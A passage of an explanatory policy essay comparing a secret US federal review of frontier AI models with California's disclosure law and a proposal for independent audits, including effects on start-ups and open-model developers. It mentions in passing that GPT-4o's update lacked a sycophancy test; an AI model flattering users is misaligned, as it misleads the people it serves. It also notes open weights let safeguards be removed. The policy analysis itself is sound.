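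Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations before the government makes the final decision, on the grounds that these centres do not depend on money from developers. But they rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they check. The paper also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be simpler and would address the more serious complaint. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without published criteria a rejected hospital network cannot tell whether it failed a requirement or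 lacked connections.

### Smaller and open-model developers

Most of the companies that have seen the rules are large. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

A start-up that has not read the framework cannot tell whether its next model might be covered, so it cannot plan for the delay or warn its investors. Google can more easily delay a product for a month. The start-up may also have nobody with the clearance to discuss a classified result.

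Open-model developers have a further problem because, once they publish a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. A company that hosts its model can give it to 20 partners, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Because an open release can't be reversed, it is fair to test an open model more carefully beforehand, but its developer also has a greater need to know the rules.

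The review also cannot reach foreign developers who don't want to take part. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and CAISI and the British institute published their assessment a week later. They could tell the public what the model could do, but they had no power to delay its release. If the rules slow down American open models but not Chinese ones, businesses that want to run a model on their own computers may choose a Chinese one, with whatever weaknesses it has.

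### Disclosure in California and a proposal for audits

California took a more public approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model's abilities dangerous. They also had to publish a report when releasing a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protected employees who raised concerns.

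The California law lets each company set its own threshold, which everybody can read, while the federal order has the government set one that almost nobody can read. The Californian method lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one relaxes its standard, but a company can choose an easy threshold from the start, and a published report is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The law also identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easier to verify than hacking ability, but a developer with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model below the limit.

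*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors check whether frontier companies' claims about safety and security are true. Auditors would see confidential information that the companies could not reasonably publish. The four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

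Audits could solve part of the secrecy problem, because an outsider could confirm that a test was sound without publishing its questions. They would cost more than disclosure, and if companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have a reason to be lenient. The main advantage of audits over the federal review is that they can examine how a company makes decisions as well as what one model can do. For example, before the GPT-4o update, an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.
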